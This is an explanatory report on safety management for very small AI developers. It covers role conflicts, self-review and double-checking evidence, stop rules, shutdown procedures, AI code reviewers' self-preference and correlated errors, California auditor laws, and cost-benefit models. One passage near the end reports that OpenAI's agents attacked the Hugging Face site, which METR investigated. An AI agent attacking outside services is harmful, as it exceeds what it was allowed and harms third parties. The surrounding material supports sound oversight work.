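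European data protection law limits which roles one person can combine. Some organisations must appoint a data protection officer to advise them and monitor their compliance. The officer may have other duties only if these do not create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered an officer at a German company who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must judge each case based on the organisation's structure and internal rules. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that the posts of data protection officer and works council chair were incompatible.

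A founder who decides what data her product collects would almost certainly fail this test. The law has no exception for small organisations that need an officer, though many do not need one. The duty depends mainly on what an organisation does, such as handling health data on a large scale. Two people who run a popular symptom checker could therefore have to hire an officer even though a larger company that sells spreadsheet templates would not. The officer may be an outside contractor.

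The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person makes sure that somebody checks each device before release, that the technical documents are current, and that the company monitors its products and reports incidents. Larger manufacturers must have this person inside the organisation. Those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or total assets may use somebody outside, provided that the person is "permanently and continuously" at their disposal. The regulation also protects the person from any disadvantage for doing the job properly.

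The regulation requires qualifications and experience but not independence, so it does not forbid a suitably qualified founder from taking the role herself. Its concession helps small companies that lack expertise, but does not address the conflict of interest when a founder has the expertise and a financial reason to approve her own device.

### How well people find their own mistakes

People who check their own work carefully can find many of its defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed records from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own work before testing it. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. The true shares were probably lower, because the records could not include defects that nobody found.

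In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked people to solve logical problems and give their arguments. The participants then judged what they thought were other people's arguments, one of which was their own. Among those who did not recognise it, more than half rejected it (56% in one experiment and 58% in another), and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. People can evidently see flaws in their own reasoning but look for them less hard when they know it is theirs, which may be why some errors survive. The experiments used short puzzles, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a safety assessment.

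Extra reviewers help, though by less than simple arithmetic suggests. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet containing eight deliberate errors. Working alone, they found 63% on average. When they met in groups of three, the figure rose to 83%, but the meetings found nothing new and only pooled what the members had already found. If each person had missed errors independently of the others, three people would have found

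1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%.

Even two would have found 86%. The lower result suggests that some errors were hard for everyone to find, and a second developer with the same training may well overlook the same flaw as the first. None of the students had built the spreadsheet, so the study shows that adding reviewers helps but doesn't measure how much more people miss when they review their own work.

Hospitals provide the best evidence that a second checker can achieve very little. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. In 92.5% of those cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, and only 36 doses (1%) were checked independently. For these 3,563 doses, the researchers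 found no significant link between double-checking and errors. When nurses double-checked without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower, but those nurses may have been more careful or may have chosen their cases well.

A small randomised trial was more encouraging. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, placed 43 pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency with two planted mistakes. Nurses caught a wrong dose in 9% of cases with a single check and 33% with a double check, a difference that could still be due to chance. They caught a wrong vial in 54% of cases with a single check and 100% with a double check. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little good evidence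 to conclude that two checks were better than one.

None of these studies looked at AI developers or people whose income depended on passing the work. They measure how well people notice errors, which is only part of role conflict, so they may understate the problem for a founder with salaries to pay. They also don't support adding a second signature for its own sake. A colleague who is told "it's fine, I tested it, can you just confirm?" is in much the same position as most of the nurses in the children's hospital.

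### Which roles one person can combine

The evidence supports letting one person hold more roles than the stricter models allow, but not all seven. The table applies to developers whose founder is the accountable executive.

| Further role | Can the founder hold it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Yes | She writes down which risks she has accepted and why |
| Safety manager | Yes, with less confidence as the hazard grows | For a high-hazard product, somebody else reviews her ratings |
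| Incident lead | Yes | Another person can switch the product off, and she does not investigate a serious incident alone |
| Report receiver | Yes, if she has no staff | Employees also need somebody else to whom they can report her |
| Evaluator | In part | She sets the limits before testing, and for a high-hazard product somebody else chooses some of the tests and judges the results |
| Auditor | No | Somebody who neither did the work nor gains from its approval does the audit |

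The first three answers rest mainly on aviation practice and on the lack of a realistic alternative. No study in this section compares accidents at small companies that combine these roles with accidents at companies that separate them. If such a study found a large difference, the answer for the safety manager would be the first to change.

The evaluator role is the hardest to decide. Self-review finds perhaps half of the defects, which is too many to give up, and the founder may be the only person who can build the tests. But it also misses many defects, which may be acceptable for a tool that handles the chess club's minutes. For an agent that sorts reports of gas leaks, a tester who has not heard the founder's explanation is more useful than another hour of her own checking.

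The argument against a founder acting as her own auditor is partly about what "audit" means. An audit checks whether her own account of her safety work is right, so her repeating that account adds nothing. The FAA's periodic review of records is a useful habit for a lone developer, but she should call it a review and not tell customers that she has had an audit.

A company of four can fill some of these gaps with its own staff. One engineer can test another's code, and either can take charge of the off switch while the founder is away, but neither can comfortably audit the founder, who pays them.

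## What can stand in for a second person

A founder who holds every safety role can get some of the benefits of a colleague without hiring one. The founder whose agent sorts tenants' repair requests, for example, could ask another developer to question her risk ratings, pay a contractor to do some of the safety work and teach a friend to switch the agent off. AI tools can also check her code, although they missed many faults in recent tests.

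### An outside reviewer for four kinds of decision

CASA suggests an independent reviewer for four tasks, which the table applies to the repairs agent.

| Task | What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reviews the assessment and the decision to accept the risk | Rates the danger of a missed gas leak before seeing the founder's rating |
| Management of change | Reviews the plan for the change and its risk assessments | Checks that the founder has repeated the gas-leak tests on a new model |
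| Investigation | Investigates, or helps to | Reads the logs and talks to the landlord after a missed leak |
| Audit | Audits the safety management system | Picks ten fixes from the hazard log and checks that they exist |

A founder who can get only a few hours of somebody's time should probably spend them on having changes reviewed, because the reviewer can stop a bad change before it reaches tenants. An audit or investigation usually finds a problem after the agent has been running with it for a while. Reviewing a change might take two or three hours and a yearly audit a day, but these are guesses, and a new reviewer will need extra time to learn how the product works.

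The review achieves little if the reviewer hears the founder's conclusion first, as most of the second nurses did in the children's hospital. The founder should send the evidence and hold back her own rating until the reviewer has written one down. She could also weaken the review by choosing a friendly reviewer or replacing one who objects. If she records every objection and her answer in the hazard log, a later reviewer can see what she overruled.

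The audit is the most expensive of the four tasks. In its 2021 advice to regulators, also called *SMS for Small Organizations*, the international aviation group accepts that a contract auditor may be a financial burden for a very small company. It suggests, without giving evidence, that a self-assessment may work as well as a formal audit for such a company. The group's 2015 advice to companies was stricter and recommended a yearly independent audit. A self-assessment is probably enough for a tool that summarises a chess club's minutes, but not for one that handles reports of gas leaks.

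### Mutual review between small developers

Two small developers could review each other's work without paying for it, though it would take time. The closest practice in the aviation guidance is sharing information. *SMS for Small Organizations* suggests doing this through regular safety meetings, by video if travel is difficult, and a shared database of incident reports with the names removed.

Mutual review would go further, because each developer would examine the other's decisions. Each might visit the other for half a day every three months. The visitor would read the hazard log, ask for the test results behind the riskiest recent change and try the off switch. Both would sign a confidentiality agreement, and direct competitors should look for other partners.

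Two developers who review each other's work may each go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment. Three developers can avoid this by reviewing in a circle, so that nobody reviews the person who reviews them. Even so, an hour with a gas engineer could teach the repairs founder more than a day with another programmer, who may share her blind spots.

### Stop rules written before the results

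A stop rule specifies in advance which test result will block a release. It reduces role conflict because the founder commits herself before she knows what she would lose by blocking the release. She might write that she will not release the agent if it marks more than one gas leak in 200 as routine. The rule should also fix the test messages and the number of runs, so that she can't repeat the test until the agent passes. Emailing the rule to somebody else is free and creates a dated record of it.

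The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the agent misses none of the gas leaks in *n* test messages. Its true miss rate *p* could still be fairly high, because a bad agent sometimes gets lucky. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a miss rate of one in 200, *n* is about 600. With 50 messages, a perfect result rules out only miss rates above roughly 6%. An agent that misses one leak in 50 would complete a 50-message test with no misses more than a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that the messages vary as real ones do, so 600 near-copies of the same complaint would be much weaker evidence.

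Scientists use a similar method called preregistration. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, publicly filed their plan for the main part of their study before they began it. They predicted that an AI reviewer would cost at least 30% less at medium effort than at high effort, and they reported that the actual saving, 20%, fell short. After collecting the data, they corrected 11 of their 90 answer labels, disclosed the change, and published the results under both sets of labels. A founder who finds a faulty test can likewise keep the old rule on file, explain the change and record both results.

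Stop rules do not cover hazards that nobody has thought of, and a founder with no outside check can still ignore them. They are harder to ignore if a customer holds a copy. Stop rules are also useful after release. If the founder has written that two missed leaks in a month mean switching the agent off, somebody else can act on the rule while she is away.

### Reserved hours and a contracted safety manager

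The simplest remedy for lack of time is to schedule fixed safety hours, as CASA suggests. Three hours a week comes to about 150 a year. A lone founder could also rule out releases in any week when she has missed those hours, since she is most likely to skip them just before a release. The hours still take time from product work, and a founder who already works seventy hours a week may do the safety work badly.

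A contractor can add hours for safety work. Australian aviation rules let a small operator contract a safety manager but do not let it outsource its safety management functions. The operator must nominate a specific person to CASA, name them in its manual and give them the full induction and training. The chief executive must also make sure the contractor has enough time for the work. An AI developer could likewise contract one named person who keeps the hazard log, sees the test results and speaks to the founder before each release. A subscription that produces a safety manual would not give the company anyone who knows its product. The founder would remain accountable in either case.

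A good contractor has expertise, knows about problems at other companies, and can question the founder's ratings. But a contractor who keeps the hazard log should not also audit it, so the company still needs someone else to do the audit. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, four hours a week would cost about $20,000 a year, which many very small developers could not afford.

CASA warns that a contractor who works off site may learn little about how staff really behave and may be harder for staff to talk to. A contractor with many clients may also be unavailable when one of them has an accident, an audit or a busy season. This problem could be worse for AI companies, because several of a contractor's clients may depend on the same model supplier and would all need help at the same time if an update caused trouble.

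CASA recommends a formal contract and a service level agreement, which sets out what the company can expect. For an AI developer, the agreement should cover weekly hours, the response time in an emergency, and who takes over if the contractor is busy. The founder should also ask how many other clients use the same model.

### A stand-in and a shutdown procedure

An alternate safety manager is someone the regulator has already approved to take over if the usual one is away or leaves. CASA wants alternates to be trained in their extra duties, including accepting risks and using the emergency plan. It also suggests a notice period long enough for the operator to find, train and nominate a successor, because casual staff may leave quickly and pilots often move to better jobs. A notice period doesn't help if the person becomes unavailable without warning, such as when a founder has a road accident.

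AI developers usually have no regulator to approve a stand-in, so the founder should write down what the stand-in may do. The stand-in should probably be allowed to stop the product and warn customers, but not to release a new version or accept a new risk. This limited role requires little training. It also requires only an account that can disable the product, which is safer than sharing the founder's password.

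Emergencies can impair people's judgement, which is CASA's reason for writing down the steps in advance. The shutdown procedure for the repairs agent could fit on one page:

1. Act if the agent misses two gas leaks in a month, if it contacts strangers, or if a landlord asks for it to stop.
2. Disable the agent's account and withdraw its access to email and to the landlords' systems. Send a test message to confirm that it has stopped.
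3. Redirect tenants' messages to each landlord's emergency contact.
4. Tell the landlords and the hosting company what has happened.
5. Keep the logs, and do not restart the agent.

The third step is easy to forget. If the stand-in only switches the agent off, a tenant who reports a gas leak may get no answer, which could be more dangerous than the fault that led to the shutdown.

Once or twice a year, the stand-in should carry out the procedure using only the written instructions, while the founder watches silently. This will reveal expired passwords and missing steps. The procedure cannot control copies of the product that users have downloaded, and it fails if the founder and the stand-in are away at the same time. As a backup, the founder could program the agent to pass every request to a person if she has not checked in for two days. This would make the agent safer even if nobody had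 noticed her absence, though she will sometimes trigger the change by forgetting to check in.

### Whether AI models favour their own work

A founder who writes code with an AI model can also ask a model to review it. The review costs very little, and the model has no financial stake in the release. But it may favour its own work. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research in which language models rated their own answers too highly, and later work suggesting that they rate any text more highly when it is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If the later work is right, a model from another company may also favour the code if the code is predictable to it.

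The size of the bias varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated answers to Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Some models rated their own answers up to 38% lower than other judges did, and others up to 90% higher. These figures can mislead because a strong model's answers may deserve higher marks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore proposes comparing each model's ratings of its own answers with a separate estimate of their true quality. A founder cannot easily tell whether her own model overrates or underrates its answers, so it makes sense to use a different one for review.

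### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second model adds less than a founder might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. If *n* answers all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they contain about as much information as this number of independent answers:

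*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Two answers from different models would count as 1.26 independent answers, and thirty would count as only 1.65. Two answers from the same model would count as 1.05, because its errors had a correlation of 0.906.

Better models may be even more likely to make the same mistakes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.771. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, two people would be equivalent to about 1.67 independent forecasters.

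A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A founder who uses several AI reviewers should therefore read each objection, even if the other models disagree with it. This takes more of her time, because some objections will be mistaken.

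### How many faults AI reviewers find

The most recent test shows that even new models accept a lot of faulty code. Shen and colleagues asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests but could not see what the agent had said about its work.

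| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

About 167 in every 1,000 Django changes that pass the usual tests are wrong, by the researchers' count. Opus at high effort would let roughly 75 of those through. False alarms were less common. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. When they rejected a wrong change, they usually named the real defect.

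The miss rates are uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have required something that the original request did not. Accepting some of those changes may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product relies on AI code review, but that interest is unlikely to explain the results, which are evidence against relying on such a review alone.

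*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well older and smaller models could find 174 known defects in open-source projects. The best systems found about a third of them. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini criticised and revised their own reviews, they found 46% and 49% of the most severe defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. Useful comments may give a founder too much confidence in a reviewer that misses most defects. She can check how much a tool misses by planting a few known faults in her code and counting how many it finds.

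Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI tools should help human reviewers but not decide alone whether a change goes ahead. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that existing review systems missed many defects when the evidence emerged over several rounds of discussion and revision. These studies do not show whether AI reviewers are better or worse than a founder who checks her own code carefully, because none of them tested people on the same task.

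They do support some uses better than others:

| Task | Is an AI reviewer suitable? |
|---|---|
| Looking for faults in every code change | Yes, as an extra check whose objections the founder reads |
| Approving a change without human review | No, because it accepts too many faulty ones |
| Confirming another model's approval | Only weakly, because their errors overlap |
| Suggesting hazards missing from a risk assessment | Worth trying, but these studies did not test it |
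| Auditing the founder | No, because she controls what it sees and can run it again |

The last problem also affects ordinary code review. Shen and colleagues cite research in which AI judges gave different verdicts between runs or when the instructions were reworded. A founder who wants to release on Monday could keep rerunning the AI judge until it approves. Her stop rule should therefore fix the model, the instructions and the number of runs in advance.

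### Outside help in late 2026

Free tools are the easiest help to get. The UK's AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models, which a developer can use to repeat the same tests before each release. Founders can learn from other companies' failures in the public AI Incident Database. AISI and its American counterpart also publish evaluations of leading models, which may help a developer choose a supplier but do not cover what her own product does with the model. Developers in the EU can also seek help from regulatory sandboxes as they open.

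Paid reviewers are harder to assess, because AI auditing has few established qualifications. California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set the criteria by 1 January 2028. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary.

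Small developers can already borrow one of the criteria for verification organisations, which may charge the companies they assess a normal market rate as long as the fee does not depend on the result. A founder could put that condition in any contract with a reviewer and pay in advance, so that the reviewer would not lose the fee by objecting. An audit that meets the state's standards could count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, though it would not settle the case.

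The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits it covers. They may not audit a company if their relationship with it could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and the public can report misconduct. SB 813 describes the covered audits as checks of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a friend could still read a founder's hazard log without registering. But two developers who audited each other's compliance with Californian law might need to register even if neither paid the other, and their arrangement could breach the independence rule.

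The state has not yet set the registration fees. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analysed an earlier draft of the bill, estimated that the programme would cost the responsible agency $5 million to $10 million a year. If only a few auditors register and the fees have to cover much of that cost, small clients may pay higher prices for audits.

Little is publicly known about what very small developers pay for safety reviews, or how many buy them. One known figure comes from a case involving a much larger developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR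 used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A review of a three-person company's product would need only a small fraction of that computing, but the company would have to find the reviewer and pay for their time.

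## How cost and benefit change with size

Outside reviews, contractors and reserved safety hours all take money or time from a very small company. Whether they are worth it depends on how much harm they prevent. Both that harm and the money and time required can change with the company's size.

### A break-even model

The yearly cost of an SMS has a fixed part and a part that grows with the company:

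cost = *F* + *vn*

*F* covers work that takes about the same time in any company, such as learning the rules, writing the manual and arranging an outside review. *n* is the number of staff, and *v* is the yearly cost per person of things like training and safety meetings.

The yearly benefit is the harm that the system prevents:

benefit = *p* × *L* × *s*

In this formula *p* is the chance of a serious accident in a year without the system, *L* is the loss from such an accident, including a money value for injuries and deaths, and *s* is the share of these accidents that the system prevents. The system breaks even when cost and benefit are equal, which gives a break-even share of

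*s* = (*F* + *vn*) / (*pL*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company behind the agent that sorts tenants' repair requests has four staff. Its safety management system costs a fixed $12,000 a year plus $2,000 per person, or $20,000 in total. Without the system, the company has a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $4 million of damage, such as a gas explosion after the agent marks a leak as routine. The expected loss is $80,000 a year, so the system pays for itself if it prevents at least a quarter of such accidents.

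In many industries the danger grows roughly with the number of staff. If the expected loss stays at $20,000 a year for each person, the same costs give these results:

| Staff | Yearly cost | Cost per person | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $14,000 | 70% |
| 4 | $20,000 | $5,000 | 25% |
| 20 | $52,000 | $2,600 | 13% |
| 100 | $212,000 | $2,120 | 11% |

Fixed costs make up most of the cost of a safety management system for the smallest company, but very little of it for the largest. This is the economic case for giving small companies lighter duties.

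The case is weaker for software, because a product can reach many more people without any new staff. If a lone developer's product had an expected loss of $400,000 a year, a $14,000 system would pay for itself by preventing 3.5% of that loss. If the expected loss were $500, as it might be for a tool that summarises a chess club's minutes, the same system could never pay for itself, and the developer would need a much cheaper one.

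The share *s* includes only accidents that the company would not have prevented without a formal system. A founder who already tests every release will therefore gain less from such a system than a careless founder who uses it.

### The American aviation figures

The FAA published enough figures with its 2024 rule to apply the model to real companies. Before it settled on the thirteen exceptions for lone pilots, the agency considered two full exemptions, one for charter and commuter operators that use only one pilot-in-command (the pilot responsible for the flight) and one for air tour companies with fewer than 100 flights a year. It decided against both because it wanted every commercial operation to have an SMS.

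The first group had 548 of the 1,848 charter and commuter operators (30%). Leaving them out would have saved $3.0 million of the $35.3 million yearly cost (8.5%), or about $5,500 per operator in the group, compared with an average of about $19,100 across all 1,848. The FAA also looked for accidents between 2015 and 2019 that had killed or seriously injured people and whose risk an SMS could have reduced. It found 35, and one of them (3%) involved an operator in this group.

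For air tours, the exclusion would have covered 377 of 715 companies and saved $1.6 million of the $7.1 million annual cost. That is about $4,200 per excluded company, compared with an average of $9,900 across all 715. The FAA found four relevant air tour accidents and did not count preventing any of them as a benefit lost by excluding these companies.

The next table splits the operators into those the agency might have excluded and the rest. The last column uses an assumed cost of $25 million per accident, a figure chosen only to make the comparison possible.

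| Group | Operators | Yearly cost | Cost per operator | Relevant accidents in five years | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, one pilot-in-command | 548 | $3.0m | $5,500 | 1 | 60% |
| Other charter and commuter | 1,300 | $32.3m | $24,800 | 34 | 19% |
| Smallest air tour companies | 377 | $1.6m | $4,200 | None listed | Cannot be calculated |
| Other air tour companies | 338 | $5.5m | $16,300 | 4 | 28% |

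At one accident every five years, the first group's expected loss is $5 million a year. An SMS that costs the group $3.0 million a year would have to prevent 60% of such accidents to break even, three times the share that the larger operators need.

This is weak evidence for exempting the smallest operators because it depends on a single accident. A second one would have halved the break-even share to 30%. If accidents were proportional to cost, the group would be expected to have about three of the 35, and it would have one or none by chance almost a fifth of the time. The FAA found ten more accidents in 2020 and 2021 that an SMS might have prevented. Nine were in charter and commuter flying, and the FAA says these included single-pilot operations. The absence of accidents among the smallest air tour companies is even weaker evidence, since there were only four air tour accidents in total.

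The groups are also uncertain. The FAA did not know how many flights each air tour company made, so it counted companies with one aircraft instead. A company whose only helicopter makes ten sightseeing flights a day would pass 100 flights within two weeks but still be in the group. The charter group is also much wider than the lone pilots who received the thirteen exceptions, because it can include companies with one pilot-in-command and several mechanics. Only 275 charter and commuter operators had a single employee, so at least 273 of the 548 in the group, or about half, must have had other staff. These figures cannot show whether the relief that the FAA did grant was worthwhile.

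### What the cost estimates leave out

The FAA estimated what an SMS costs small operators by asking a small number of companies that already had one, working out an average cost per aircraft and multiplying it by the size of each fleet. Its published range for companies with one to nine aircraft is $4,730 to $42,580 a year, and the upper figure is almost exactly nine times the lower. In the model's terms, the agency set the fixed part *F* of the yearly cost at zero. Its figures therefore cannot show whether small operators pay more in proportion to their size, because the agency assumed that they do not.

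Its separate paperwork estimate does include a fixed part. The estimate assumes that every charter and commuter operator, whatever its size, sends three hazard notices a year and spends eight hours on each. That comes to 24 hours and about $2,200 per operator, which is large compared with the $4,730 total for a company with one aircraft.

The one-off cost of setting up the system starts at $8,100. For charter companies with up to nine aircraft, the FAA estimates this cost at 0.1% to 0.7% of revenue and the yearly cost at 0.1% to 0.4%. For fleets of 100 to 500 aircraft, both are between 0.2% and 0.3%. Air tour companies with one or two aircraft, which the agency assumes have fewer than five staff, would spend a much larger share, with 1.8% of revenue going to setup and 1.1% to running the system every year afterwards. If such a company kept 5% of its revenue as profit, the yearly cost would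 take about a fifth of that profit. The revenue figures are adjusted industry averages from 2017, so the costs could take a considerably larger share of revenue for a company that has a bad season.

Small operators and their associations thought the estimates were too low. LifeFlight of Maine, an air ambulance service, said that its own costs had been about three times as high, and that it could not pass them on because medical insurers do not pay for an SMS. The FAA replied that it could not assess the claim without more detail. NBAA (2023), the American business aviation association, objected that the rules were very prescriptive and that some operators would find them hard to implement. In its original proposal, quoted in Informa Markets' *Smaller operators contemplate the costs of the FAA’s proposed Safety Management System*, the FAA did not expect small companies to need more managers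 or staff, and thought that those with few aircraft could keep their records on paper or in a spreadsheet. That may be true, but somebody with other work still has to spend time on the system.

The largest omission is the cost of fixing the hazards that an SMS reveals, which the FAA left out because nobody can know it in advance. Phoenix Air Group, an operator that commented on the rule, reported that its fixes had cost anywhere from nothing to hundreds of thousands of dollars, the latter when it had to modify aircraft and take them out of service for weeks. A fix can be just as expensive for an AI developer if the safest answer is to remove the feature that customers pay for. A company gets little from an SMS if it cannot afford to fix the hazards it finds. The founder should add the cost of fixes to *F* + *vn* when she can estimate it.

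Perhaps no one will ever check whether the American estimates were right. According to The Air Current, the policy analysts Dudley and Mannix have pointed out that US agencies rarely compare a rule's predicted costs and benefits with the actual ones.

### Whether an SMS reduces accidents

The model needs a value for *s*, the share of accidents that the system prevents, and research does not provide one. The FAA acknowledges a lack of studies documenting lower accident rates under an SMS.

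Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, reviewed research on systems that protect employees from injury and illness. Most results were favourable, but the reviewers could not recommend for or against any particular system because the studies were few and of moderate quality. The Institute for Work & Health's plain summary of the review, *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), stresses that this reflects a shortage of research and does not mean the systems fail.

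Five years later, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), found more studies but no clearer answer. It began with 2,009 articles and kept 37, only three of which concerned aviation. Eighteen of the 37 studies relied on survey answers about safety, and the other 19 used more objective measures such as injuries or observed behaviour. Two studies found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems, but those companies may have been safer before they applied for certification, so the systems may explain little of the difference.

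The evidence is thinnest for rare disasters, where a company most needs help because it cannot learn from experience. Only four studies in the review compared objective safety results in industries with this kind of risk, and their findings were inconsistent. One American study found only weak evidence that companies with few everyday injuries also had fewer catastrophic accidents. A developer whose agent rarely makes small mistakes should therefore not assume that the agent is unlikely to make a catastrophic one.

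The only randomised trial among the 37 studies covered 15 manufacturing sites. It improved the companies' safety programmes, for instance by involving workers more, but the researchers did not report whether fewer people got hurt. Thomas concludes that these systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, which is a stronger claim than four inconsistent studies can support. He is more convincing when he reports that he could not identify which elements mattered most, and suggests that the effort a company puts into the whole system may matter more than any single part.

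In a study of small and medium-sized companies in Spain, those that combined technical precautions with attention to people and organisation had the fewest injuries. This suggests that safety management can work in smaller companies, but the study did not compare them with large ones. It also covered injuries to workers, whereas most of the harm from an AI product falls on people outside the company.

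It is unclear whether a safety management system works better or worse in a very small company than in a larger one. Three people in one room already tell each other about most problems, so a formal reporting system may add little. But a company with no written tests or hazard log may gain a lot from its first few hours of safety work.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) reports that RAND Europe, a research institute, found 2,147 reviews of workplace safety measures, of which 53 met its criteria. Researchers evaluate safety measures in such different ways that their results are hard to combine. For its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, the ATSB is looking for common weaknesses in airlines' systems. It began the study after several investigations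 found significant problems in how operators set up and used these systems.

A company can have a safety management system without using it properly. In 2020, a helicopter crash at Calabasas, California, killed nine people. The company had an SMS, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that its failure to use and oversee the system properly contributed to the accident, according to the FAA. A witness made a similar point about railways, telling Canada's parliament that two companies can look the same on paper and that a system's effectiveness depends on the maturity of the safety culture behind it, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

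A founder can roughly estimate *s* for her own company. After a year, she can mark the serious problems in the hazard log that she would probably have missed without a scheduled test, an outside reviewer or a user's report. If there are none, the system probably isn't worth running, or she isn't looking hard enough for problems.

### When paperwork displaces safety

Some critics think safety systems can make a company less safe. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker, Drew Rae and David Provan have argued that organisations do a lot of work in the name of safety that does little to make the job safer. Staff fill in forms because an auditor will ask for them, and managers come to treat the completed forms as evidence that nothing is wrong.

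According to Thomas, safety management systems grew out of a collection of common-sense practices, and companies keep adding to the list without removing anything because no manager wants to be the one who dropped an element just before an accident. Since every company limits what it spends on safety, each addition takes time from the rest, and the important parts may suffer. He calls this a "dilution of effort" and considers it a real possibility, though he has no direct evidence that it has caused accidents.

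The time lost to documentation should be a worse problem in a very small company. If a founder has 150 hours a year for safety and spends 100 of them on documents, she has 50 left for testing the product, talking to users and fixing what she finds. A large company can hire someone to write the documents, but a lone founder has to write them herself, which takes up the time of the person who best understands the product.

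Thomas sets out two replies from defenders of these systems. The first is that some measures do not need a trial. Nobody has run a randomised experiment on parachutes, and a company does not need one to know that it must find the cause of an accident to prevent the next one. The second is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of proof does not justify doing nothing when people could be hurt.

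The parachute comparison works well for some elements but badly for the system as a whole. A founder clearly should investigate a missed gas leak and make sure a second person can switch the agent off. Whether she needs a written statement of safety objectives is much less clear. The precautionary principle has a similar weakness, because it supports taking some precautions but doesn't indicate how many hours to spend on each. If paperwork takes time from testing, caution could equally be a reason to write less.

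Some documents, such as a stop rule, a one-page shutdown procedure or a hazard log, are clearly worth having because they change what somebody does. Once a year, a founder could check whether each page of her manual does this and delete those that don't, unless the law requires them. The criticism therefore supports a short manual but is a poor argument for having no system. *FAA Releases Final Safety Management System Rule*, from EAA, a pilots' association that worried about the rule's effect on single-pilot companies, calls an SMS "an excellent tool when organizations fully embrace it".

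### What the EU's AI Act costs a small company

Cost estimates for AI law are even less certain than those for aviation, because most of the duties do not apply yet. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a company providing a high-risk system would spend at most around €10,000 on compliance if it already followed standard business practice. Verification would cost some of these companies another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

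The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal to amend the Act, repeats these figures but states that no reliable calculation of the cost exists. The original estimate also left out duties that lawmakers added later, such as the AI literacy duty. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early and got 44 responses. Of those who answered a question about the extra yearly cost of the literacy duty, about 36% put it at up to €10,000 and 17% at up to €50,000, though the duty has since become lighter. Only about a quarter of the companies had fewer than ten staff, while almost half had more than 750, so the answers are weak evidence about the smallest ones.

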